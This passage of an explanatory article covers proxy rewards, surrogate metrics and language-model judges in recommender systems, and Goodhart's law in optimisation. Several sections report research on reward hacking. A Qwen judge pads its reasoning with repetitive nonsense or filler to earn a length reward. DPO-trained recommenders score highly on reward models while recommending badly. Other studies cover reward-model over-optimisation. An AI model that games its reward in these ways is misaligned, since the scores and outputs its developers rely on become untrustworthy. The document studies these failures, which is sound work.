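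That figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 79 percent of the full measurements showed no significant effect, and a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have agreed with them 79 percent of the time. The first 14 days also make up 22 percent of the period that the method was predicting. The results for launches are more informative. The full measurement supported 79 percent of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the early prediction. Those launches would have included 65 percent of the changes worth launching and none that the full measurement showed to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53 percent more tests, which is feasible if each takes two weeks instead of two months.

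*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experience from a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, which is the same metric measured early.

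However, the known reversals, in which early results point to the wrong decision, mostly involve changes to content quality, as does the choice between a repair film and a crash compilation. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it had classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the comparison group. For some users, Facebook removed ranking terms that demoted clickbait and other low-quality content. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

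Predictions fitted to ordinary records are considered less reliable. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, in which a range of statistical methods applied to such records, including some with detailed controls, often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect and sometimes got its sign wrong. But biased estimates can still rank changes correctly, and two organisations at the workshop reported that launch decisions based on surrogates of this kind generally agreed with the long-term results.

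All these tests compare whole versions of a system, and an early reading of retention works well for that. But it makes a poor reward for one recommendation, because whether Ana comes back next week depends on everything she saw this week. Netflix, Spotify and Pinterest therefore compute their rewards from signals they can connect to a particular item.

### Netflix: predicting the missing feedback

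Pan and colleagues ultimately want to improve member retention, but they consider it impractical to optimise for retention alone. They train the recommender on a *proxy reward*, calculated from what a member did with a recommended title, such as playing it, completing it or giving it a thumbs-up. Rewarding plays alone is a strong baseline, but optimising too heavily for plays promotes titles that members click on and then find disappointing.

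Since completions and thumbs arrive late or never, a second model predicts them from the feedback so far. Suppose a play is worth 1, a completion 5 and a thumbs-up 3 (invented numbers). On the first evening, Ana watches two episodes of a series about a cycling team. The model gives her a 60 percent chance of completing the series and a 30 percent chance of a thumbs-up, so the reward is

$$1 + 0.6 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 3 = 4.9.$$

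A week later Ana has watched six of the eight episodes. The model raises the two chances to 90 and 40 percent, and the reward becomes 6.7. Netflix can train on the earlier reward of 4.9 immediately instead of waiting for her to finish.

Pan and colleagues concede that the reward still depends only on observed behaviour, because the predictions are computed from that behaviour. They argue that the prediction step is still useful because people can reason more easily about a simple function of completions and thumbs than about a complicated function of early viewing. The predictions can also correct for differences in who gives feedback, since many members never press a thumb button.

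Netflix refines the reward by trial and error. Engineers form a hypothesis about which behaviour reflects long-term satisfaction, write a new reward, train a policy on it and run an A/B test. Pan and colleagues report that models with better offline scores often have flat or negative results in these tests, usually because the proxy reward does not fully match long-term satisfaction. They explain the design but give no figures for how much the proxy rewards have improved retention.

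### Spotify: valuing a habit

Maystre and colleagues set out to recommend podcasts that people had never tried. The existing system chose the show that a person was most likely to start playing. Theirs also estimates how much the person would listen to the show afterwards. In simplified form, the value of recommending a show is

$$P(\text{tries the show}) \times E[\text{later listening} \mid \text{tries the show}].$$

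If Ana has a 10 percent chance of trying a celebrity interview and would then listen for 20 more minutes on average, the interview's value is 2 minutes. A cycling podcast has a value of 6 minutes if she has only a 6 percent chance of trying it but would then listen for 100 more minutes on average.

The system represents every show by two lists of numbers, which Maystre and colleagues call its "clickiness" and "stickiness" vectors. It combines the clickiness vector with a list that describes Ana's tastes to estimate how likely she is to try the show, and combines the stickiness vector with the same list to estimate how likely she is to return to it on many later days.

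This makes the late outcome much easier to measure. The system looks for a recommendation's effect on Ana's relationship with one show, rather than on her whole relationship with Spotify. It records her past listening to that show, which a recommendation can visibly change. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on a form of the surrogacy condition, because the recommendation's long-term effect has to pass through that record. The calculation also credits the first recommendation with the listening that would follow if Spotify's existing system made the later ones. This is a reasonable way to divide the credit, but the estimate may become outdated when another team changes the home page.

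In an A/B test, the two methods chose different podcasts for 63 percent of users. For these users, the new method led to 81 percent more minutes of listening attributable to the recommendation. This effect is far larger than most in this field, partly because the measure is narrower. If Ana gives up another podcast to make time for the cycling one, her minutes on the cycling podcast count in full even though her total listening hasn't changed. The result shows that choosing by first plays alone misses many podcasts people would have kept listening to, but not how many more people stayed with Spotify.

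### Pinterest: rewarding what happens next

Pinterest, where people save images for projects such as recipes, began by searching its logs for behaviour that precedes regular use. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked at people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 percent of them were active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Given one person from that 4 percent and one from the rest, a model using a single day's behaviour could identify which was which 65 to 70 percent of the time.

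Some signals predicted the opposite outcome once Wang and colleagues accounted for how many images people had seen. People who clicked a lot were more likely to become regular users, but people who scroll past more images also have more chances to click. When the researchers divided clicks by the number of images shown and compared the result with each person's usual rate, more clicking predicted a lower chance of becoming a regular user. Saving images and exploring related ones predicted regular use under both methods.

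The reward therefore covers the rest of the visit as well as the recommended image. It is a discounted sum like the one Xin and colleagues use, so later actions count for less. Suppose Ana opens a picture of a bicycle rack, saves a related picture straight away and downloads another at the fourth step. If each action is worth 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for the first picture is 1 + 0.9³ ≈ 1.73. A second reward encourages images unlike any the person has engaged with before. A penalty applies when somebody opens an image, leaves it almost immediately and does nothing valuable afterwards.

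Rewarding later downloads and screenshots in tests on Pinterest's home feed increased visits with at least one meaningful action by 0.36 percent and weekly users by about 0.1 percent. The tests ran for three to four weeks on 1.5 percent of Pinterest's traffic.

The penalty was less successful at first. It counted any image abandoned within one second, and overall home-feed results improved, but longer measurement showed retention falling among less frequent users. Half a second was a better threshold for this group. In a month-long test with separate thresholds, the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups. An early signal can therefore predict return well for one group and badly for another, and an average across all users can hide the difference.

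Wang and colleagues justify their rewards by arguing that deeper actions lead to longer visits, longer visits to a faster return, and a faster return to retention. They acknowledge that the evidence for this chain is observational. Free time could explain much of the pattern, because on a quiet Sunday Ana may both explore for longer and come back sooner. The A/B tests are better evidence because they show that adding the rewards brought a few more people back, though not why.

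### GenRec: weighting the training examples

Li, Houthooft and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, describe a Netflix ranker built on a language model, which reads a member's viewing history as text and scores every title in the catalogue. Instead of training it only to predict what members played, Netflix gives each example a weight from separate reward models. Leaving out other training goals, the quantity that training reduces is

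$$L = -\sum_j w_j \log p(i_j \mid h_j),$$

where $i_j$ is the title a member engaged with, $h_j$ is the member's history and context, and $w_j$ is the weight. If the reward models give Ana's cycling documentary a weight of 2 and a film she chose on impulse a weight of 0.5, the same prediction error counts four times as much for the documentary.

The reward models give more weight to engagement that tends to bring members back, leads them to explore more of the catalogue or continues over time. Other weights serve Netflix's business aims, such as balancing films against games and live events, so $w_j$ is not purely an estimate of long-term value. Li and colleagues at Netflix found in early experiments that reinforcement learning improved the results further, but they kept the weights because training with them takes less compute and is more stable.

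An online test ran GenRec on about 10 percent of Netflix's traffic for four weeks. The unnamed core metric rose by 0.006 percent. If it counted members who stay, that would be six more for every 100,000 who would have stayed anyway. The gain was statistically significant, but the test replaced the whole ranker, so it can't show how much the reward weights contributed.

### Return is not the same as benefit

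The four systems use different early signals, but most of them aim at continued use.

| System | Early signals | Late outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix proxy rewards | Plays, completions and thumbs, some of them predicted | Keeping a subscription |
| Spotify podcasts | Trying a show, and past listening to it | Listening to the same show over the following weeks |
| Pinterest downstream rewards | Saves, downloads, new interests and abandoned images | Returning more often |
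| GenRec | Plays and ratings, weighted by reward models | Returning, exploring and continued viewing |

Pan and colleagues reason that satisfied members are more likely to stay. Using retention to measure satisfaction means assuming the reverse, that members who stay are satisfied, which is a weaker inference. Ana may keep paying for Netflix because she has forgotten to cancel. Still, a monthly payment is probably better evidence of value than a visit to a free service. Spotify's outcome is also useful evidence, because a person who chooses the same podcast week after week presumably likes it. Pinterest's outcome is harder to interpret. Somebody who finds the right bicycle rack on Monday and has no reason to return on Tuesday may have benefited most, but that visit would be scored as a failure if the reward were based on return.

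The late outcome in a surrogate index can be something other than whether people return to the service. A service could ask 20,000 people, 60 days later, whether they were glad of the time they had spent there, and use their answers as $Y$. Survey answers about single videos could be among the early signals. The index would then predict a judgement much closer to what Ana wants. However, autoplay and free time could still mislead it in the same ways, and the people who had left by day 60 would be the hardest to survey.

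## Can a language model stand in for the human judge?

A service can learn about a video from surveys and return rates only after people have watched it. A *language-model judge* is a language model that scores content against written criteria in place of a person. It can read a video's transcript before anyone has watched the video.

Ana's service might use a language model to catch misleading health videos, such as the one about hibiscus tea. The engineers write a criterion, for example "Answer yes if the video tells viewers to replace a prescribed medicine with an unproven remedy." People and the language model each label the same sample of videos by that criterion. If their labels agree closely enough, the engineers can run the model on the rest of the catalogue and use its answers in the value formula or the training reward. A large language model may be too slow or expensive for this,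 so engineers often train a smaller model to imitate its labels. The smaller model copies the large model's mistakes and adds some of its own.

Chatbot developers used this method early. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers gave a language model a written principle and two responses to the same request, and had it choose the less harmful one. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the chatbot, although people still judged helpfulness. Language-model judges are now also used in recommender systems. Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, call them standard practice for checking content and search queries at scale. Pinterest, for example, uses them to label over a million items a day.

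### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks don't need a judge because software can check whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics and programming. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) describes training on such tasks with *verifiable rewards*. If the question is 17 × 23, a program compares the answer with 391 and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the task is to write code, the program runs the code on test cases.

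Taste can't be checked this way. A program can only check the claim "Ana would be glad she watched this" against her behaviour and her survey answers, which are both proxies. Two viewers could also disagree about the same video without either being wrong.

*ReflectRec* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial check. A language model reads what a person has watched and writes a short note about the person's preferences. A verifier then tries to work out the viewing history from the note. If Ana's note reads "practical films about cycling", the verifier should recover the repair film, but it would learn little from "enjoys a good story". If the verifier recovers too little of the history, the system writes a new note. On two public datasets of film ratings, the full system placed the right film in its top ten more often than an earlier method did, by 16.25 and 4.46 percentage points.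 But that system also uses what similar people watched later, so the gain can't all be attributed to the check. The check also tests only whether the note fits Ana's history. If she watched twenty crash compilations and regretted them all, a note saying that she loves them would pass.

### How well judges did at Netflix

Dong and colleagues tested judges on four yes/no questions from Netflix's recommender, which can answer a user's request in text and suggest a title. Two concern Netflix's guidelines on sensitive content, and the other two ask whether the text or the suggested title answers the request. Annotators labelled the test items using Netflix's production guidelines.

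The study's measure is *macro-F1*. For each possible answer, it combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and then averages the results for "yes" and "no". Suppose 50 of 1,000 health videos break the rule about medicines. A judge that always answers "no" is right 95 percent of the time, but its F1 is 0.97 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so its macro-F1 is only 0.49. Tossing a coin scores about 0.5 at best.

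Dong and colleagues compared a leading general-purpose model, with and without written reasoning, with a leading model built for reasoning.

| Question | General model, answer only | General model, reasoning first | Reasoning model, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the request sensitive? | 0.901 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| Does the reply follow the sensitivity guidelines? | 0.622 | 0.619 | 0.580 |
| Does the text answer the request? | 0.892 | 0.876 | 0.863 |
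| Does the title answer the request? | 0.513 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

The judges did well on two of the four questions but little better than chance on the last, which is the closest to making a recommendation. The labels may explain some of that failure. If annotators often disagreed about whether a title suited a request, no judge could have matched them reliably, and the paper does not report how often they agreed.

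Reasoning before judging usually made the judgements slightly worse. Dong and colleagues suspect that models trained heavily on mathematics apply a mathematical style of argument to questions it doesn't suit. They cite two smaller models, Mistral-7B, which improved on all four questions when it reasoned first, and Qwen2.5-7B, which is better at mathematics and improved on only two. This is weak evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

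They then trained the smaller models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for matching the annotators' label and 0 otherwise. Mistral improved, but Qwen's score on sensitive requests fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Its reasoning also shrank from about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 170, because quick guesses earned as much reward as long deliberation. To stop this, the researchers added a reward for length, but Qwen then produced repetitive nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, and its score fell to 0.210. With a penalty for using fewer than 1,000 tokens, Qwen produced about 990 tokens of coherent filler and scored 0.760.

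The version that worked pays for length only when the answer is correct:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.0002\,L & \text{if the answer is correct and } L < 1{,}000 \\ 1 & \text{if it is correct and } L \ge 1{,}000 \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. A correct answer after 500 tokens earns 1.1, and a wrong one earns nothing however long it is. Qwen's score on sensitive requests rose to 0.851. On the title question it reached only 0.572, so better training did not make it a good judge of titles.

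### Reranking posts on X

Judging whether a post expresses hostility is easier than judging whether Ana will be glad she read it, because researchers can define hostility in writing. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge whether posts were hostile while people browsed X. Their final paper, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, appeared in Science, but the detailed figures here come from the 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*.

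The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts before it appeared. A small model picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 then answered eight yes/no questions about each one, such as whether the post expressed dislike for supporters of the other party or support for political violence. A post with at least four yes answers counted as hostile. The extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in a parallel experiment. People in the control groups kept their original feeds.

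To train the small model to imitate GPT-4's judgments, the researchers had GPT-4 label 50,000 posts as political or not and used 45,000 of them for training. The small model's F1 was 0.936 against GPT-4's labels on the rest and 0.913 against people's labels on 300 posts. The small model took about half a second per batch. To save more time, the researchers put up to ten posts in each GPT-3.5 request and reused the scores of posts that appeared in several feeds. If a request took longer than eight seconds, the software recorded "no" for that question, so a slow connection could make a hostile post look acceptable. The whole process added about three seconds when someone first opened the feed.

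In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day study. After three days without changes and a week of reranking, they rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | Effect on warmth | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.11 | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | −2.48 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

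Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, which gives the findings some support. People also reported less anger and sadness while browsing when they saw fewer hostile posts, but these differences had disappeared by the survey after the study.

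This is stronger evidence for a judge than agreement with raters, because the outcome came from the users themselves. It doesn't prove that hostility alone made the difference, because only political posts moved, so people with fewer hostile posts also saw less politics. In *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, a summary for the publisher of Science, Beckwith adds that nobody knows whether the effects last.

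A platform would also care about engagement. The study found no significant change in likes, reposts or visits. People shown fewer hostile posts spent 42.2 minutes a day on X, compared with 46.8 in their control group. That 10 percent gap could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a loss that would matter to a company.

The language model only scored the posts. People had decided that hostile posts should appear lower, and that decision is open to dispute. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team moved posts instead of removing them because of concerns about censorship.

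### Training a recommender on unreliable scores

If a judge wrongly scores one post in a feed, one post ends up in the wrong place. The damage can be greater when the scores are used to train a recommender, because training makes the recommender choose more of whatever scores highest, including items scored too high by mistake.

*Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* (Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models trained on users' ratings and other feedback, for recommenders that predict the next item in a person's history. The reward models predicted poorly compared with simple averages, such as predicting that everyone will give a book its average rating. Across four datasets and two measures of error, they had the lowest error in only two of eight comparisons. A person interacts with a tiny part of a catalogue, so the reward model has to extrapolate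 to nearly everything else.

The researchers then trained recommenders against these models with PPO and DPO, two methods that chatbot developers use. PPO makes choices with high reward-model scores more likely. DPO learns from pairs of choices, and here the reward model picked the better one in each pair. The table below shows the results on Amazon book reviews. Its last column shows how often the top ten included a book that the customer went on to rate at least 4.5 stars.

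| Training | Average reward-model score | Right book in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating past choices | 4.28 | 5.9% |
| PPO | 4.45 | 1.8% |
| DPO | 4.86 | 0.2% |
| Exponential reward weighting | 4.34 | 6.4% |

On the books, DPO earned the highest reward-model scores and made by far the worst recommendations. Chidambaram and colleagues call this reward hacking and say that PPO and DPO earned the highest scores on all four datasets, but their results support the second claim only for the books. On the smaller of two film datasets, DPO's recommendations collapsed while its reward-model score fell by 13 percent, so something other than exploiting the reward model must have gone wrong. All of these tests used old logs, so a good recommendation counted as a failure if the customer never chose that item.

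Their alternative, *exponential reward weighting*, does without a reward model. Like GenRec at Netflix, it gives each past choice a weight in training, but it computes the weight directly from the user's own feedback $r$:

$$w = e^{r/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a book that Ana rated five stars counts $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as much as one she rated three. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it counts about 55 times as much, so a single careless rating can make the recommendations much worse. With $\lambda = 4$ it counts only 1.6 times as much, so the recommender mostly imitates past choices. In the tests on public data, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best.

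Chidambaram and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that noisy ratings can do. With probability $1 - \delta$ (delta), the new policy's expected reward is no more than

$$2\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2N/\delta)}$$

below the old policy's, where $N$ is the number of items and $\sigma$ measures the noise in ratings. The limit grows slowly with the catalogue, but it is very loose. With 1,000 items, $\delta = 0.05$ and noise of one star, it allows a loss of 9.2 stars on a scale where the largest possible loss is four. The test results are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

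Their claim that the method cannot hack its reward is true of errors in a reward model, because the method doesn't have one. The reward $r$ can still be a poor proxy, as watch time can be.

Chidambaram and colleagues didn't test language-model judges, which may do better on unfamiliar items. Their reward models represented items only through users' behaviour, while a language model can use a description of what a book is about. A smaller model trained to imitate a judge's labels would still have to extrapolate to items unlike those the judge had labelled.

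### Agents that propose the reward

At YouTube, language models also help write the reward itself. Wang and colleagues gave this job to agents, which are language models that can run software, and used live tests to choose which proposals to keep.

One agent searches YouTube's logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and writes new reward formulas based on them. It then trains a model on each formula and checks how well each model's predictions match a separate measure, such as which videos people watched for a long time. Comparing the models by their training error would be misleading, because a reward based only on clicks is easier to predict than one that also includes satisfaction. A second agent chooses the most promising candidates for live A/B tests and drops those that do badly. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the test results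 at the end.

The agents added a factor to the reward that reflects whether a person is actively engaging with the site. In a live test, this raised YouTube's main site-wide metric by 0.05 percent (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.08). In two weeks, the agents also found settings for four numbers in the reward that raised the same metric by 0.05 percent, after engineers had tried for months without success. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, and the agents ran around a hundred experiments a week, while a person could run ten at most.

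That speed makes lucky results more common. If all hundred experiments were live tests of useless changes, two or three would still show a statistically significant gain. Any change that raises the chosen metric also passes a live test, and Wang and colleagues do not name their metric. If that metric is time on the site, the agents have become faster at finding rewards that keep people there.

### Weaknesses of judges, and what developers do about them

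Most checks on a judge measure agreement with raters, but raters can't tell what Ana would get from the bicycle repair film, so a judge can agree with nearly all of them and still be wrong about her. Developers can add information about her to the judge's instructions, such as the notes that Kim and colleagues generate, or combine the judge's score with a survey model, but neither method makes up for missing evidence about what she already knows.

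A model judge also repeats its mistakes. If three people each err on 2 percent of videos independently, a majority vote errs on only about 0.1 percent. Three copies of one model may all misread the same joke, so their vote could still err on nearly 2 percent. At Netflix, taking the majority of eight answers raised the general model's score on the sensitivity of replies from 0.622 to 0.690 when it answered directly, but lowered it from 0.619 to 0.574 when it reasoned first. Dong and colleagues think voting reinforced the unhelpful reasoning. They recommend human oversight and fairness audits, and describe judges as "decision support" for people, not a replacement for them.

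The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Dong and colleagues told one model to judge as each of 1,500 different characters, and its macro-F1 on one of the two sensitivity questions ranged from 0.416 to 0.792. They propose, but haven't yet built, a model trained to pick a suitable character for each question from a set that people have approved. This would also let operators see whose viewpoint produced a verdict. The best character's score may be partly luck, so that character would need testing on new items. If the range is for the question about sensitive requests, even the best character did worse than the plain instructions, which scored 0.901. Piccardi and colleagues took a simpler approach. They asked eight narrow questions with written definitions, which left less room for interpretation than asking whether a post was harmful.

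Cost is the easiest problem to reduce. Suppose one judgement costs a hundredth of a cent. Judging five billion recommendations a day would cost $500,000, and judging a thousand candidates for each would cost $500 million. But if the service adds ten million videos a day and judges each one once, it pays $1,000 a day and can reuse the scores for everybody. This works for a question such as whether a video gives dangerous medical advice, but not for whether Ana would be glad she watched it, because that score applies only to her and may be out of date by next month.

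## What happens when a proxy is optimised?

A recommender that uses a proxy, such as clicks, predicted survey answers, early readings of retention or judges' scores, chooses the items that score highest. Those items are a biased sample. Some score highly because they are good and others because the proxy overrates them, so their scores overstate their value. The economist Charles Goodhart described a version of this problem in monetary policy in 1975. *Goodhart's law* is better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

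### The best of a thousand videos

Suppose a service has 1,000 videos it could show Ana. Each has a true value $G$ to her, but the service sees only a proxy,

$$M = G + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ (xi) is the error. Let value and error be independent, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the service could see $G$, it would choose a video worth 3.24 on average, because that is the expected maximum of 1,000 draws from such a curve.

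Instead it chooses the video with the highest $M$. The variances of independent quantities add up, so $M$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the highest of 1,000 proxy scores averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.58. Half of the variance in $M$ comes from value, so on average half of any score is value:

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m = \frac{m}{2}.$$

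The chosen video is therefore worth about 2.29 on average. This is well below 3.24 and only half its score, but a video chosen at random would be worth 0 on average.

We can estimate the chosen video's value for other amounts of bell-curve error by multiplying 3.24 by the correlation between proxy and value. The correlation in this example is 0.71. If it were 0.2, the figure platform staff gave for typical survey models, the chosen video would be worth about 0.65.

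Choosing from more videos still helps. The video with the highest proxy score out of a million would be worth about 3.4. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign". As selection becomes stricter, the correlation between proxy and value among the selected items falls towards zero, but their average value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that this also holds when value and error are correlated, as long as both are normal and value varies more than error.

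### When errors can be enormous

Errors that follow a bell curve are rarely more than three or four standard deviations from the mean, but errors in recorded behaviour can be much larger. If Ana falls asleep with the television on, she may add eight hours of watch time to a service where most visits last minutes. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

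A perfect video, worth 1, scores above $m$ if its error is above $m - 1$, while a worthless video, worth 0, needs an error above $m$. The table shows how many times as likely the perfect video is to score above $m$ as the worthless one. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, and the power-law error exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-2.5}$ (for $x$ of at least 1).

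| Score to beat | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 11 | 40,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

With normal error, a higher score is always better evidence of value. With exponential error, the evidence eventually stops improving as the score rises. With power-law error, it eventually gets weaker, because very high scores come mostly from huge errors. For example, a perfect video is only 2.5 percent more likely than a worthless one to score above 101.

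In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out the exact conditions. They keep only the top fraction $\alpha$ of items by proxy score and study the correlation between proxy and goal among those items as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. They call the effect *weak* if the correlation goes to zero and *strong* if it becomes negative. In the table, a power law with exponent $\beta$ has a density that falls as $x^{-\beta}$, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail. All exponents are above 3, and the theorems leave out a few borderline values.

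| Goal | Error | Result among the top scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Weak: the correlation reaches zero and the average goal stops rising |
| Normal | Normal | Very weak: the correlation stays positive but shrinks slowly towards zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Strong: the correlation becomes negative |
| Power law, exponent $\gamma$ | Power law, exponent $\beta$ | The correlation approaches 1 if $\gamma < \beta$; strong if $\gamma > \beta$ |
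| Unbounded below | Power law with the heaviest tail where the goal is worst | Infinite: the average goal falls without limit |

The word "strong" can mislead, because in the first four rows selecting by the proxy can't do worse, on average, than choosing at random. The error in these rows is independent of the goal, so a better item is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one. In the third row, the average goal value rises at first and then falls back towards the random level, so over-optimising loses the earlier gains.

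Selecting by a proxy can do worse than selecting at random only if the proxy's errors depend on the goal, as in the last row. Majka and El-Mhamdi give another example, in which the largest errors tend to occur on the worst items and stricter selection drives the average goal value down to its minimum. In their example, a lighter tail makes the goal value fall faster, so the weight of the tail is not enough to predict the damage when goal value and error are related.

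For a bounded goal and power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the strong effect can begin when the selected fraction is about $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, it can begin when fewer than the top 14 percent are selected. A service that shows the top ten of 1,000 videos selects 1 percent, and would need a correlation of 0.99995 to avoid the effect. These figures apply to an unfavourable case. If good items can also be extremely good, the effect may not begin until selection is much stricter.

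El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose user's tastes drift towards whatever it has shown, and tested it with a measure that underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure's correlation with the user's satisfaction was 0.8. But the setting with the best test score produced a satisfaction of only 986, while the setting that satisfied the user most produced 56,539. They describe the simulation as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real services.

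### Over-optimising a reward model

Training a policy against a reward model is also a form of selection, because it makes high-scoring choices more common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score throughout. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise.

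They measured optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the new policy makes the same choices as the original and grows as the two diverge. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold reward from reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$ (invented values). The gain peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7, returns to zero at about 7.4, and is negative after that.

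Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They fitted the same formula to how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to human-written ones. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the effect and may have made it worse.

Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the policy close to the original. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original. The reward models tested in the paper seemed to have light tails. However, the gold score in the 2022 experiments fell, when it should have kept rising if the errors were light-tailed and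 independent. This suggests that the errors depended on what the policy produced. The reason is probably that reward models are least reliable on outputs unlike those they learned from, and hard optimisation produces more of these.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers (here $M$ is a count, not a proxy score). If $K$ is the KL divergence and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, the gain over the original policy is at most

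$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Choosing the best of $N$ answers corresponds to $K = \ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$. With unlimited data, the formula then gives a ceiling of 3.4 standard deviations, close to the 3.24 in the video example.

Suppose a developer has 3,000 comparisons and $p$ is 1 percent. The second term in the formula is $\ln 61 \approx 4.1$, which limits the gain to 2.9 standard deviations. Choosing the best of more than about 165 answers can't raise that limit, and it risks over-optimising. Collecting a hundred times as many comparisons, 300,000, raises the limit by only 45 percent, to 4.2.

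In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the highest gold reward reached grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, as their theory predicts. The fit was good, though plain $\ln M$ fitted nearly as well. A language model supplied the preferences, so the result still needs testing with people.

### Choosing things we do not want

People often choose things they would rather not have chosen, which pushes some of a proxy's errors in the same direction. A service can't average these out as it could many random errors, such as those caused by Ana falling asleep. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees that the guests have emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when some of them were hoping the host would take the bowl away.

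Their model divides each user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. Ana visits the service because she expects to benefit. Each video is worth $\bar{v}$ to her while she is interested, and costs her $W$ in time she could have spent elsewhere. After each video there is a probability $q$ that she wants another. Once she has had enough, each video still has a probability $p$ of drawing her into the next one, which now costs her time and gives her nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the content's *moreishness*. The expected net value of a visit, $S$, and its expected length in videos, $T$, are

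$$E[S] = \frac{\bar{v} - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If the first expression is negative, Ana doesn't visit at all. Suppose $\bar{v} = 1.5$ and $W = 1$.

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Videos per visit | Net value to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
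| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

A service that measures only the length of visits cannot distinguish the second and third rows, since both changes raise the length from 10 videos to 14. One change benefits Ana, but the other takes away most of the value of her visit. If the service makes its videos more moreish still, its figures improve until she suddenly leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the level that produces the longest visits gives the user zero net value.

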